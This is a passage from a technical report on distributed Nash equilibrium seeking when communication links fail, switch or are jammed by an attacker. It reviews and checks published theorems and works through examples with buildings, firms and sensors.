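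Kundu and Chatterjee also describe a weaker condition, which restricts only the long-run share of time spent communicating. Suppose that the m-th cycle has 3m units of communication and then m units of silence. The long-run share is 75 per cent, but no T₀ works for every window because the silences grow without limit. If 75 per cent is above the threshold, V still goes to zero from any initial state at time zero. But the guarantee weakens over time. If a building's needs change just before the m-th silence, the bound allows the resulting error to grow by a factor of e^(bm) before the links return, and this factor increases without limit as m grows.

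### Two simulated games

Zhai and colleagues ran the electricity game under three schedules, each lasting about 100 units of time. The periodic one alternates five units of communication with five of silence. In the uneven one, communication periods last 4 to 6 units. The irregular one has the intervals [0, 7), [10, 12), [16, 22), [29, 33.5), [38, 38.5), [48, 57.9), [63, 69), [76, 82) and [87, 95). The paper gives different extremes for some of these, so those in the table are calculated from the intervals.

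| | Periodic | Uneven | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest communication time | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Longest silence | 5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Longest cycle | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Quasi-periodic ratio θ/P | 50% | 33% | 3% |
| Ratio in the worst cycle | 50% | 37.5% | 5% |
| Ratio over the whole run | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the irregular schedule, the worst cycle has half a unit of communication followed by 9.5 units of silence, so a condition applied to every cycle could require communication for at most 5 per cent of the time. The average-ratio condition can use ϑ = 0.5, but only if T₀ is at least 8, because the links work for just 5 of the 26 units between times 22 and 48.

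The actions and the estimates converged to the equilibrium under all three schedules.

The other game places five wireless sensors on a plane. Sensor i's cost is i·|p_i|², where p_i is its position, plus i times the sum of its two coordinates, plus the squared distance to one or two other sensors. At the equilibrium all five sit at (−0.5, −0.5), where the distances are zero and the rest of each sensor's cost is at its minimum. Zhai and colleagues drew the starting positions and estimates at random between −15 and 15 and used the irregular schedule. The sensors converged, as they did in a comparison run with permanent links.

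These runs are easy tests. Both games pass the diagonal dominance test, so no player is very sensitive to what the others do. The paper does not state the action gain, which directly affects how far the players drift during a silence. Since no run failed, the simulations don't show how much silence the players can survive.

### The theorem does not cover its own simulations

Zhai and colleagues say that the three schedules satisfy their theorems. The following check, made here, finds that they do not.

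Write e for |x − x*| and d for the size of all the estimation errors together. For silent time, Zhai and colleagues first obtain

dV/dt ≤ −kγ₃e² + 2kπ₁ed + kπ₂d²,

where γ₃, π₁ and π₂ are positive constants that depend on the game and the network. They then replace −kγ₃ by +√k·γ₃. The bound is still true, since the right-hand side only gets larger, and it is now a positive quadratic form, which is convenient for defining b. But −kγ₃e² was the pull of gradient play towards the equilibrium, and the new bound counts it as a push away.

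Let η₁ and η₂ be constants such that η₁(e² + d²) ≤ V ≤ η₂(e² + d²). The new term alone makes b at least √k·γ₃/η₁. In communication time the coefficient of e² is only −kγ₃, so a is at most kγ₃/η₂. Since η₂ ≥ η₁, it follows that b/a ≥ 1/√k, and the required ratio is

b/(a + b) ≥ 1/(1 + √k).

This exceeds one half whenever k is below 1, and the theorem's other conditions force k below 1. One of them is k < (γ₃π₂/π₁²)², with

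π₁ = α(γ₄/2 + N|P|) and π₂ = 2α√N·|P|.

Here α is the Lipschitz constant of a single player's slope, γ₄e bounds the slope of the part of V that measures the actions, and |P| is the size of the matrix P. Since (u + v)² ≥ 4uv for any two numbers, π₁² is at least 2α²γ₄N|P|, so γ₃π₂/π₁² is at most γ₃/(αγ₄√N). This last fraction can't exceed 1, because γ₃ measures how fast gradient play lowers the action part of V, and that speed is at most γ₄e times the size of F, which is itself at most α√N·e.

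The theorem therefore always requires the links to work more than half the time, and every simulated schedule has a ratio of one half. (The paper's formula for b also contains an eigenvalue of the wrong matrix. Read literally, it still gives b ≥ a, and the conclusion is the same.)

The actual required ratio is far higher than one half. Take the electricity game on the one-way ring of five, with V = ½e² + p·d². For any p, the theorem permits gains only up to about 0.006, and the required ratio is above 92 per cent. With permanent links, Ye and Hu's rule converges on the same ring for any gain up to about 0.23. The required ratio also approaches 100 per cent as the gain k shrinks, although slower players drift less during a silence and should need the links less.

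Keeping the term −kγ₃e² removes that defect, because a and b are then both proportional to k when k is small. With the best choice of p, b is about 15k and a is at most 4.2k, so the required ratio is at least 78 per cent. This still doesn't cover the simulations, because the inequality dV/dt ≤ bV allows errors to grow exponentially during a silence. With frozen estimates the slopes are frozen too, so each action moves at constant speed and its error grows linearly.

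### A silence is one gradient step

The players' drift can be calculated exactly. The calculations from here on use only the rule above and the Jacobians of the two example games, and do not come from Zhai and colleagues.

Suppose that every estimate is exact when the links fail, and that the silence lasts for a time T. Player i's slope stays at F_i(x(0)) throughout, so at the end

x(T) = x(0) − kT·F(x(0)).

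This is a single step of gradient play with step size kT. If an error pattern belongs to the eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian, the silence multiplies it by 1 − kTλ. The error shrinks if kTλ is below 2 and grows, with its sign reversed, if kTλ is above 2. The largest eigenvalue sets the limit:

- in the electricity game, kT < 2/2.6 ≈ 0.77;
- in the Cournot game, kT < 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

A silence up to that length brings the buildings closer to the equilibrium. Suppose they enter it at (21, 5, 1, 13, 16), about 23.2 from the equilibrium, with slopes (34.7, −8.9, −27.3, −12.1, −15.8). If kT = 0.5, they end the silence at (3.65, 9.45, 14.65, 19.05, 23.9), only 1.9 from the equilibrium. If it lasts twice as long, building 1 keeps cutting until it reaches −13.7 units, and the five end up 26.1 away, further than they started.

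The firms overshoot sooner because each one reacts to all the others. If all six are one unit above the equilibrium, every slope is 7. They reach the equilibrium when kT = 1/7 but don't detect it, because even their estimates of their own outputs are frozen. At kT = 2/7 they are one unit too low, and at kT = 1 they are six units too low.

In the sensor game, the limit on gain times silence length is 1/6, because the steep costs of sensors 4 and 5 give the Jacobian a largest eigenvalue of 12. The longest silence in Zhai and colleagues' irregular schedule lasts 9.5 units, so it would do no harm by itself if the gain was below about 0.08 in the electricity game and 0.017 in the sensor game. Even at 0.08, gradient play with exact information would shrink the buildings' errors like e^(−0.17t), which is fast enough to converge within 100 units of time. Gains of this order would explain why the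 simulations converged.

A frozen estimate ages from zero to T, and a constant delay of T sets similar limits. If every player always acts on information that is T old, an error pattern dies out only if kTλ < π/2, which means kT below 0.60 for the buildings and 0.22 for the firms. *Seeking Nash Equilibrium in Non-cooperative Quadratic Games Under Delayed Information Exchange* (2026) proves that its own algorithm, which runs in rounds, also becomes unstable beyond a certain learning rate. The algorithm still converges at some rates above the one the paper guarantees to be safe.

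### What the links must repair

A silence that exceeds the limit need not be fatal, because the next communication time can undo the damage. Suppose for a moment that the links are so fast that the estimates are exact throughout communication time. Over a communication time of length θ followed by a silence of length T, an error pattern is multiplied by

e^(−kλθ)·(1 − kλT).

For any positive z, |1 − z| is at most e^(0.2785z), with equality at z ≈ 4.59. So in every quadratic game with a symmetric, positive definite Jacobian, the error shrinks at the rate kλ while the links work and grows at a rate of at most 0.2785kλ while they don't. This is the earlier argument again, with a = 1 and b = 0.2785 in units of kλ, and the threshold is

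0.2785/1.2785 ≈ 21.8 per cent.

With fast links, any schedule that keeps the communication ratio above 21.8 per cent leads to the equilibrium, whether or not the schedule is regular and whatever the gain. This threshold cannot be lowered, because some schedule just below it fails. In the Cournot game with k = 1, cycles of 0.183 units of communication and 0.656 of silence reverse the sign of the six firms' common error without changing its size, so the firms never reach the equilibrium.

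Shorter silences need a smaller share of communication time. If kT is below the limits of the last subsection, the silence does no harm and any positive ratio works. Much longer silences also need a smaller share, because the error grows linearly during silence and shrinks exponentially once the links return. After a silence of 10 units with k = 1, the firms need about 2.2 units of communication to end the cycle closer than they began it, a ratio of 18 per cent. After 100 units, they need 4.6, or 4.4 per cent. During the 100-unit silence, however, a common error of one unit grows to 699 units. The ratio determines whether the players eventually converge, but it doesn't measure how far they stray on the way, which may matter more for a firm or a vehicle.

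Actual links aren't that fast. On the one-way ring of five, the estimation errors decay like e^(−0.14t), so a communication time of five units only halves them. The players then enter the next silence with wrong estimates, and with a large gain the errors could build up. A small enough gain prevents this. Consider one full cycle of a schedule that repeats. The links multiply the estimation error by some factor q below one. The actions move by an amount proportional to k. So for small k,

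new action error ≤ (1 − c₁k)·(action error) + c₂k·(estimation error),
new estimation error ≤ c₃k·(action error) + (q + c₄k)·(estimation error),

where the constants depend on the game, the graph and the schedule but not on k. Both errors die out if c₁k·(1 − q − c₄k) > c₂c₃k². Divide by k, and the left side tends to c₁(1 − q) while the right side tends to zero, so the condition holds for every small enough k.

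This works at any positive communication ratio, provided that F is strongly monotone and Lipschitz and the network is strongly connected. It also works for irregular schedules in which every window of some fixed length contains at least a fixed amount of communication. The theorem's limit of b/(a + b) on the ratio therefore comes from its proof, not from what the players can survive. The players are limited by the length of the silences multiplied by the speed of the actions. Convergence is slow, because each cycle shrinks the errors only to about 1 − c₁k of their previous size.

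### Players who look at their own actions

Deng and Luo's change, in which each player uses its true action x_i instead of the estimate y_ii, also helps during a silence. With this change, each player moves towards its best reply to what the others were doing when the links failed, and slows down as it approaches.

In the Cournot game, a common error is multiplied by

3.5·e^(−2kT) − 2.5.

This stays above −1 as long as kT < ½·ln(7/3) ≈ 0.42, so the firms tolerate silences about 48 per cent longer than before. More importantly, however long the silence lasts, the firms at worst reach their best replies, which lie on the other side of the equilibrium and 2.5 times as far from it as where they started. Communication with exact estimates for kθ ≈ 0.13 is enough to make up for that.

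In the electricity game, the players can survive a silence of any length. Their best replies overshoot by only 0.4/2.2, so even if the silence never ends, they remove at least 82 per cent of a common error and about 95 per cent of an error that leaves the total unchanged. Silence of any length is also survivable in every quadratic game that passes the diagonal dominance test, including the sensor game, because the largest error among the players shrinks when each moves part of the way to its best reply. Each player can look at its own action without receiving a message, so this change requires no additional communication.

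| Largest harmless kT, with exact estimates at the start | Electricity game | Cournot game |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the frozen estimate of one's own action | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Slopes at one's true action | No limit | 0.42 |
| Actions pause | No limit | No limit |

### Shared limits during a silence

Silence also makes it hard for the players to stay within shared limits. Suppose the five buildings share a cable that carries at most 68 units. The equilibrium total of 67.3 is within this limit. But in the example above, the total rises from 56 to 70.7 during the silence, passing 68 when kT reaches about 0.41. No building can detect this, because each still uses the total of 56 from before the silence. A limit on a single building's use is easier to keep, since the building can check it without hearing from the others.

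Wang, Qin and Wen (2023), in *Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Noncooperative Game Under Intermittent Communication*, treat both kinds of limit under irregular interruptions. As in Zhai and colleagues' rule, the players update their estimates only while they can communicate, and the rule has a fast and a slow part. For private limits, each player adds a penalty to its cost and adjusts the penalty according to how badly it is breaking the limit. Wang and colleagues tested the method on an economic dispatch game, in which power generators divide the demand for electricity among themselves.

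### Pausing the actions too

The simplest protection is for every player to stop when the links stop. Nothing then changes during a silence, so b = 0, the threshold b/(a + b) is zero, and

V(t) ≤ V(0)·e^(−a·t_on).

Players who pause whenever the links drop follow the same path as with permanent links. They converge under any schedule whose total communication time is unlimited, even if the fraction of time spent communicating falls to zero. For example, if the m-th cycle has one unit of communication and m units of silence, the total communication time by time t is about √(2t), so V falls like e^(−a√(2t)), which is slower than exponential but still goes to zero. If the communication times add up to a finite total, such as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, the players stop before they reach the equilibrium. The gain k doesn't depend on the schedule, because any k that works with permanent links also works here.

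If the links are down half the time, players who pause during silences take twice as long as players with permanent links. Under the irregular schedule, they would be no further at time 48 than players with permanent links at time 20. They also give up the progress they could make during a short silence. In the electricity game, pausing would leave the buildings 23.2 from the equilibrium, while continuing to move for kT = 0.5 would bring them within 1.9. Pausing therefore wastes time when players are weakly coupled, but it is a safeguard when they are strongly coupled.

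Pausing also requires each player to notice that the links have failed. On a strongly connected network every player hears from at least one other, so it can detect the failure from missing messages, but only after a delay. During a delay of length δ it still takes a gradient step of size kδ, which for the firms is harmless only up to 0.29. Each player must also be able to hold its action still. A building can keep its thermostat setting, for example, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Finally, all players must pause together, which they can do here because all links drop together.

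*Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* gives an example in which the links don't all drop together. Two players each measure only their own payoff and vary their actions slightly to find which direction improves it. At irregular times, one or both stop updating. The analysis treats only the periods when both update as stable, and limits the share of time spent in the other three combinations, with a constant T₀ as above. In the simulation, the players still reach a neighbourhood of the equilibrium with a moderate share of interruptions, and they take longer as the permitted share approaches one.

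A designer who cannot accept the lost time can make the players move faster while they are active. *Intermittent Predefined-Time Nash Equilibrium Seeking via Event-Triggered Communication* (2025) switches the players' control on and off at irregular times and guarantees that, wherever they start, they come within an adjustable distance of the equilibrium by a deadline fixed in advance. The players also estimate and counteract unknown disturbances, and send messages only when a triggering condition is met. The paper demonstrates the method on connected automated ground vehicles.

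## What if links fail one at a time, so that the network is never whole?

When all links fail together, the players have the whole network again as soon as the links return. If links fail separately, the players may never have the whole network, because some link may be missing at every moment. They can still reach the equilibrium, since information can cross one link now and the next one later.

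### One working link at a time

Suppose three players are on the one-way ring 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 and only one link works in each round. A player who receives a number replaces its own with the average of the two.

| Round | Working link | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 → 2 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 → 3 | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 → 1 | 11.25 | 9 | 4.5 |
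| 4 | 1 → 2 | 11.25 | 10.13 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2 → 3 | 11.25 | 10.13 | 7.31 |
| 6 | 3 → 1 | 9.28 | 10.13 | 7.31 |

The network is not strongly connected in any single round, but the three players still approach a common value of 9. A changing network is jointly strongly connected if the links that appear during each window of some bounded length together form a strongly connected graph. Chen and Ma combine the links over consecutive blocks of D rounds, while others require strong connectivity over every stretch of a given length. The difference is small, since any stretch of 2D rounds contains a whole block.

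Player j's number reaches every player within N − 1 windows. Until everyone has it, the pooled links include at least one from a player who has it to a player who doesn't, and that link works at some point in the window. At least one more player therefore receives the number in each window. The window length must be bounded because otherwise the delay could grow without limit.

### Why disagreement shrinks over a window

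Each round of averaging multiplies the list of numbers by a matrix whose rows sum to one. Three rounds multiply it by the product of three such matrices, which for the ring above is

```
      5/8  1/8  1/4
P =   1/2  1/2   0
      1/4  1/4  1/2
```

Row i gives the weight of each starting number in player i's current number. The zero appears because player 2 listened to player 1 before player 3's number had reached player 1. After two windows the product has no zeros, so each player's number includes part of every starting number. If every entry of that product is at least η, the gap between the largest and smallest numbers shrinks over the two windows to at most 1 − Nη times its original size.

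This gives a general but weak guarantee. If every weight in use is at least w, the entries after N − 1 windows are at least w^((N−1)D). Here that is 1/64, so the gap must shrink by at least 5 per cent every two windows. The actual long-run rate, given by the eigenvalues of P, is a factor of eight every two windows. A permanent ring with the same weights would shrink the disagreement by a factor of 64 over those six rounds, but would need 18 messages instead of six.

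The common value depends on the order in which the links work. The three players above agree on 9, but if the links work in the order 3 → 1, 2 → 3, 1 → 2, they agree on 3.6. The ordinary average is 6. Influence also shifts within each window. In the first order, the player about to send always has half the influence, and the other two have a quarter each.

### An error that doesn't fall at every moment

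The proofs for fixed networks use a Lyapunov function that decreases at every moment. When only the link from player 1 to player 2 works and only player 3's estimates are wrong, no estimate changes, so no fixed measure of the estimation errors can decrease. Liu and Huang (2024), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games*, identify this as why earlier methods fail on networks that are not connected.

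They solve this by letting the weights in the Lyapunov function change with time. The weights come from the total squared estimation error that would still accumulate if the actions stood still from time t onwards. This total is finite because disagreement shrinks exponentially over the windows, and it has the form eᵀP(t)e, where e is the list of errors and P(t) depends on the future schedule. While the actions stand still, the total always falls at the rate |e|², because less error remains to come.

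For example, suppose a single error shrinks at rate 1 during every other unit of time and stays constant in between. If the error is 1 at the start of a unit in which it stays constant, the integral of its square over all future time is 1.66. At the end of that unit the error is still 1, but the integral over the remaining time has fallen to 0.66. After the next unit, in which the link works, the integral is 0.22.

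When the actions also change, the proof combines this total with the distance to the equilibrium in a two-by-two inequality, as on fixed networks. The proof again works only if the actions change slowly enough.

### Networks that change but stay strongly connected

Several guarantees cover a less extreme case, in which the network changes but is strongly connected whenever it works. *Distributed Nash equilibrium seeking in multiagent games under switching communication topologies* (Ye and Hu, 2020) covers a network that switches among a set of strongly connected digraphs and occasionally loses communication altogether. According to Liu and Huang, the players use leader-following estimates sped up by a gain.

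Bianchi and Grammatico's *Fully distributed Nash equilibrium seeking over time-varying communication networks with linear convergence* gives what it describes as the first fixed-step methods for strongly monotone games on changing networks. The players average their lists and then take gradient steps, as in Bianchi and Grammatico's rule for fixed digraphs, but everyone uses the same step α instead of α/ξ_i. The theorem requires each player's incoming weights to sum to one, and its outgoing weights to do the same. Under these conditions, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. Given the network's averaging strength and the game's constants, the permitted step does not depend on the number of players, although the convergence rate does.

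If the players form a one-way ring, reshuffle its order every round, and give weight ½ to the list they hear, the theorem allows step sizes up to about 0.047 for the five buildings and 0.005 for the six firms. At half those step sizes, it guarantees that the error halves at least once every 111 rounds for the buildings and every 3,100 for the firms.

Bianchi and Grammatico use a different rule for digraphs that are weight-balanced but whose weights do not sum to one. The step size it permits shrinks as the number of players grows. They tested the rule with 20 firms on a network that switched at random between a one-way ring and the same ring with extra links to firms two places ahead. Convergence was slow because the permitted step was so small, but the firms still converged with a step 1,000 times larger.

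### When influence shifts over time

Balanced weights are hard to maintain on a changing network because players must coordinate them again after each change, whereas row weights need no coordination. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Time-Varying Directed Communication Networks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nedić, 2022) applies the same averaging and gradient steps with only row weights, on digraphs that are strongly connected in every round. It replaces the fixed left eigenvector with a sequence of influence vectors, one per round. When the players' squared errors are weighted by the current vector, averaging never increases their sum.

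For six players with weights of at least ½, the worst-case bound guarantees only a 0.0026 per cent decrease in squared disagreement per round of averaging. On a one-way ring, the actual decrease is at least 25 per cent.

According to the theorem, small enough steps give linear convergence, but its assumptions are too weak. Each player's slope has to be strongly monotone only in that player's own action, but part of the proof compares two lists that differ in everyone's actions, which requires a condition on the whole game. Strong monotonicity of F is not enough either, as the following counterexample, constructed for this report, shows.

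Two players hear each other in every round. In some rounds both give weight 0.9 to player 1's list and 0.1 to player 2's, and in others the reverse. After averaging they hold the same list v, and from one round to the next it changes by

v_j → v_j − α·c_j·F_j(v),

where c is (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9). This is gradient play with unequal speeds. Now take the strongly monotone game from the section on estimates, with F = (x_1 + 10x_2, x_2 − 10x_1). With either set of weights alone, the actions spiral in to the equilibrium along a flattened ellipse, about three times as long in one direction as in the other. But if the weights switch every quarter turn, at the moment when the actions are furthest out, the error grows by a factor of 2.25 each time. A quarter turn takes about 0.57/α rounds, so a smaller step doesn't help. It only changes which schedule does the damage.

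This problem does not affect the two worked games. Each has a potential function whose derivative under unequal speeds is −Σ_j c_j·F_j², which is negative for any positive speeds. With small enough steps, the buildings and the firms therefore converge with row weights on every jointly strongly connected network, even if only one link works at a time. Balanced weights also remove the problem, because they keep the speeds equal.

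### Networks that are never whole

In aggregative games the players can track a single average instead of keeping full lists, and Liu and Huang solve this case for networks that may be disconnected at every moment. Player i keeps an estimate s_i of the average action and a correction ν_i:

```
dx_i/dt = −δ · (slope of player i's cost at x_i and s_i)
ds_i/dt = −α (s_i − x_i) − β Σ_j a_ij(t) (s_i − s_j) − ν_i
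dν_i/dt = αβ Σ_j a_ij(t) (s_i − s_j)
```

The term −α(s_i − x_i) pulls each estimate towards the player's own action, and the β term pulls the estimates together. The corrections accumulate past disagreement and cancel the permanent conflict between the two terms. If the corrections initially sum to zero, their sum stays zero, because the averaging terms cancel when added up over a balanced network. The mean of the estimates then follows the true average at rate α. In strongly monotone games, the players converge exponentially for any positive α and β and any δ below an explicit threshold.

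The network must be jointly connected over time and weight-balanced at every moment. This rules out the example with one working one-way link, since the sender would also have to receive. The working links must always form closed loops. For example, six firms could communicate around two separate one-way rings of three, then over a two-way link between firms 3 and 4, and keep alternating.

Liu and Huang (2025), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Constrained Aggregative Games*, add limits on each player's action. Each player calculates where a gradient step of size δ₁ would take it, projects that point into its allowed range, and moves towards the result at speed δ₂. It never leaves the range because it always moves towards a point inside it. Convergence is exponential if δ₁ is below 2m/l² (0.62 for the buildings and 0.041 for the firms) and δ₂ is below a threshold that depends on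 δ₁ and the network. An earlier paper by Belgioioso, Nedić and Grammatico (2019), *Distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking in aggregative games on time-varying networks*, allows limits that the players share. Its method works on two-way networks connected over every Q rounds, but it uses shrinking steps.

In general games, players need full lists of estimates, but the graph need not be balanced. He and Huang proved this in 2023 for jointly strongly connected digraphs, and *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for a Class of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Huang, 2024) restates the result. Players use gradient play slowed by a factor δ and update their estimates by leader-following over whichever links are working. If F is strongly monotone and the slopes are Lipschitz, every δ below some threshold gives exponential convergence from any starting point. The shifting influence that upset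 the two-player game does no harm here, because a player never averages its own action with other players' estimates of it, so the network can't change the player's speed.

The formula for the threshold is very conservative. Once two errors in the printed version are corrected (a stray factor of m and a missing √N), it gives at most about 0.001 for the buildings on a permanent one-way ring, where the actual limit is about 0.23. Huang extends the result to players that are machines with partly unknown dynamics. These machines estimate the unknown parameters as they go and may face bounded disturbances.

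The rule slows the actions instead of speeding up the estimates. These differ only in time scale on a fixed network, but the choice matters on a changing one because a higher gain doesn't make the links appear sooner. Suppose that each link of the three-player ring works for one unit of time, in the order 3 → 1, 2 → 3, 1 → 2. Even with infinitely fast averaging, player 3's information about player 1 is between one and four units old. *Prescribed-Time Fully Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Noncooperative Games* (2020) aims to reach the equilibrium by a deadline set in advance, and its simulations include networks that are disconnected at every moment. Any such deadline has to leave time for the necessary links to appear.

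In the electricity game, old information is harmless if each building evaluates its slope at its own true action, as in Deng and Luo's rule. The buildings then converge at any speed on every jointly strongly connected network, for the same reason as on a fixed digraph.

### Messages that arrive late

Transmission delays also make information old. *Robust distributed Nash equilibrium seeking subject to communication constraints* (2024), by Liu, Lu and colleagues, allows delays that are bounded but unknown. Liu and Huang cite it among the papers on jointly strongly connected networks.

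Bounded delays don't fundamentally change the problem. A message that takes three rounds instead of one can be treated as if it had passed through two extra players who only forward it. The argument that counts the players a piece of news has reached still works, but that number may grow by only one every D + d rounds, where d is the longest delay. The players don't need to know the delays, but they must change their actions slowly enough to allow for the oldest information they use.

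### Random exchanges

Gossip algorithms choose at random which players communicate. In Salehisadaghiani and Pavel's rule, described earlier, only one random player updates in each round, after hearing from one random in-neighbour.

The sender doesn't change its own list, so the average over all players drifts. For example, if three players on a one-way ring start with (18, 0, 0) and do nothing but average, they agree on a random number with mean 6 and standard deviation 4.2. This drift doesn't move the equilibrium, since each player keeps its true action out of the averaging. But one exchange can raise the sum of squared errors by up to 31 per cent, so the proof has to use expected values.

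Their proof relies on a lemma that the expected squared disagreement shrinks in every round on any strongly connected digraph, which is not true in general. Suppose that nine players are linked only to a tenth at the centre, whose estimate is 9 while theirs are all −1. Most exchanges copy part of the centre's error to another player, and the expected squared disagreement rises from 90 to 94.5. The argument can instead use the gap between the largest and smallest estimates, which never grows, and over enough rounds there is a positive probability that everyone has heard from everyone.

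Their convergence theorem covers games in which F is only strictly monotone. Each player's step is one divided by the number of updates it has made, which makes convergence slow. Even with exact estimates, the firms would have to make twice as many updates to halve the error. Nguyen and colleagues report that an earlier gossip method with a constant step is guaranteed only to get within a distance of the equilibrium proportional to that step.

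In a strongly monotone game without limits on the actions, however, a small fixed step is enough. At the equilibrium, with all lists equal, no exchange or gradient step changes anything, so the effect of the randomness disappears as the players approach it. The earlier argument with two coupled errors then applies to the expected squared errors, which shrink exponentially.

### Independent packet loss

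Suppose now that the five buildings use the one-way ring and each message is lost with probability ½, independently of the others. Theorems that assume joint strong connectivity do not apply directly, because whatever the window length, some link will eventually lose every message in a window. With 20-round windows, this happens about once in 4.2 million rounds.

Gossip communication is the nearest case with a published guarantee. The fixed-step argument for gossip extends to independent link failures, because it needs only random, independent communication rounds and a positive probability that information reaches every player. If players keep estimates of all players' actions, the expected squared error converges exponentially, but the argument gives no practical formula for the step size.

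Players who track only a total don't have even this. If a one-way ring loses one link, it is no longer balanced, and the corrections ν_i in Liu and Huang's rule stop summing to zero. Suppose β = 1 and the link from building 5 to building 1 fails for 0.1 units of time while building 5's estimate is 10 higher than building 1's. The buildings then underestimate the total by one unit permanently, even after the link returns. Later failures add more errors, which partly cancel but don't disappear. Two-way links avoid this problem if a failure always stops both directions at once.

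The table compares the guarantees for changing networks. Any fixed step or gain in the table must be small enough for the game and the network.

| Source | Network condition | Game | Step size | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and Grammatico | Strongly connected in every round, weight-balanced | Strongly monotone, private limits | Fixed | Linear |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Strongly connected in every round, row weights | Needs more than the stated assumptions | Fixed | Linear |
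| Belgioioso and colleagues | Two-way, connected over every Q rounds | Aggregative, shared limits | Shrinking | No linear rate |
| Liu and Huang, 2024 | Jointly connected, always balanced | Aggregative, strongly monotone, no limits | Fixed gain | Exponential |
| Liu and Huang, 2025 | Jointly connected, always balanced | Aggregative, strongly monotone, private limits | Two fixed gains | Exponential |
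| He and Huang, restated by Huang | Jointly strongly connected | Strongly monotone, no limits | Fixed gain | Exponential |
| Salehisadaghiani and Pavel | Random one-way exchanges on a strongly connected digraph | Strictly monotone, bounded actions | One over number of updates | With probability one, no rate |

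## What if an adversary decides when the links fail?

The last section's arguments about random packet loss rely on enough messages eventually getting through by chance, which is not guaranteed under a deliberate attack. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Quantized distributed Nash equilibrium seeking under DoS attacks*, point out that the losses an attacker causes need not follow any probability distribution. The attacker can also choose the most harmful timing, such as the pattern of silences that kept the six firms from ever settling, which a faulty network would produce only by accident.

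In a denial-of-service attack, or jamming, the attacker blocks messages but does not alter them. No rule can withstand unlimited jamming, as *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2016) notes, so every guarantee assumes some limit on the attacker.

### Limits that hold only on average

Feng and Hu let the attacker strike any link at any time and for any duration, alone or together with others. They assume only that its energy is limited, so that it must sometimes stop to recover. In every window of length w,

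number of attacks ≤ N₀ + w/T_f,
jammed time ≤ T₀ + w/T_a, with T_a > 1.

T_f is the shortest average time between attacks, and 1/T_a is the largest average share of time the attacker can spend jamming. The constants N₀ and T₀ allow bursts, as T₀ did in the average-ratio condition. *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017) credits this model to De Persis and Tesi, while Feng and Hu trace it to their own 2014 work.

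Time counts as jammed if at least one link is down. An attacker who jams each link of the one-way ring of five for 10 per cent of the time, never two at once, therefore jams the network for 50 per cent of the time. Jamming the links in rotation without a break counts as jamming 100 per cent of the time, which the model excludes, even though four links work at every moment. The results on jointly strongly connected networks suit this attacker better because they hold for every schedule that meets their condition, including one an adversary picks.

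### Strong averaging between attacks

Feng and Hu's rule is augmented gradient play with two strengths of averaging:

```
no link jammed:    dy_i/dt = −(slope term) − κ Σ_j a_ij (y_i − y_j)
some link jammed:  dy_i/dt = −(slope term) − Σ_j (y_i − y_j), over working links
```

The slope term changes only player i's own action. The weights a_ij include the left eigenvector, which balances the network. The gain κ must exceed (l²/m + l)/λ₂, as in Tang and colleagues' rule.

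Once every player's list equals the equilibrium, the lists stay there no matter which links fail. A jammer can therefore only affect players before then, by delaying them or driving them further away.

### The frequency and duration conditions

Feng and Hu measure the total squared error with one function, V_a, while the network is whole and another, V_b, during attacks. Four constants enter the result:

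- λ_a is the rate at which V_a is guaranteed to fall.
- λ_b is the fastest rate at which V_b can grow.
- μ is the largest factor by which the measured error can jump when the proof changes from one function to the other.
- η* is the part of λ_a that the proof sets aside to pay for those jumps. It lies between 0 and λ_a.

Each attack causes two changes of function, one when it starts and one when it ends. After N_a attacks,

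V(t) ≤ μ^(2N_a)·e^(−λ_a·t_whole + λ_b·t_jammed)·V(0),

where t_whole and t_jammed are the total times without and with jamming. Inserting the attacker's limits shows that V shrinks exponentially if

T_f > 2 ln(μ)/η* and T_a > (λ_a + λ_b)/(λ_a − η*).

The frequency condition keeps the growth from jumps below η*. The duration condition makes the remaining decay, λ_a − η*, outweigh the jamming.

With the rates from the earlier example, λ_a = 0.2 and λ_b = 0.3, and with η* = 0.05, T_a must exceed 0.5/0.15 ≈ 3.33, so the players tolerate jamming for just under 30 per cent of the time. If μ = 2, attacks must also be at least 27.7 units apart on average, twice the minimum found earlier between single switches. A larger η* permits more frequent attacks but less jamming in total. With the best η* for each frequency, the trade-off is:

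| Average time between attacks | Tolerated jammed share |
|---|---|
| Very long | 40% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 6.9 or less | None |

The 40 per cent in the top row matches the ratio threshold for links that all drop together.

A jump in the measured error can be real when the two phases need differently shaped measures. Suppose one phase weights the players' squared errors equally and the other weights them by ξ = (2/9, 4/9, 1/3), as on the three-player network above. If all the error is player 2's when an attack begins and player 1's when it ends, the two changes of measure together double the measured error. An attacker who switches often enough could then make these increases exceed the decay in the bound, even with very little jamming.

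In Feng and Hu's proof, however, the jump can be made arbitrarily small. V_a is α/2 times the squared distance to the equilibrium, and V_b is β/2 times the same squared distance. The proof requires the constants α and β to differ, but neither affects λ_a or λ_b. Choosing β close enough to α brings μ as close to 1 as desired. The frequency condition then permits attacks at any finite average rate, so only the duration condition still restricts them.

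That condition is strict. However large κ is, the formula for λ_a gives at most 2m/N, which is 0.84 for the buildings and 0.33 for the firms. If the attacker blocks every link, the formula for λ_b gives about 6.0 for the buildings and 16 for the firms, so the theorem allows jamming for at most 12 per cent of the time in the electricity game and 2 per cent in the Cournot game. If one link survives, the buildings' limit falls to 7 per cent, because the proof treats averaging over surviving links as a possible source of growth. The real tolerance is probably much higher. Each player uses its true action under this rule, so in a total blackout the buildings drift no further than their best replies.

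### When timing does the damage

The frequency of attacks matters for a more basic reason if players send messages at scheduled moments. If they transmit once a second, an attacker that jams for a hundredth of a second at each transmission blocks every message while being active only 1 per cent of the time.

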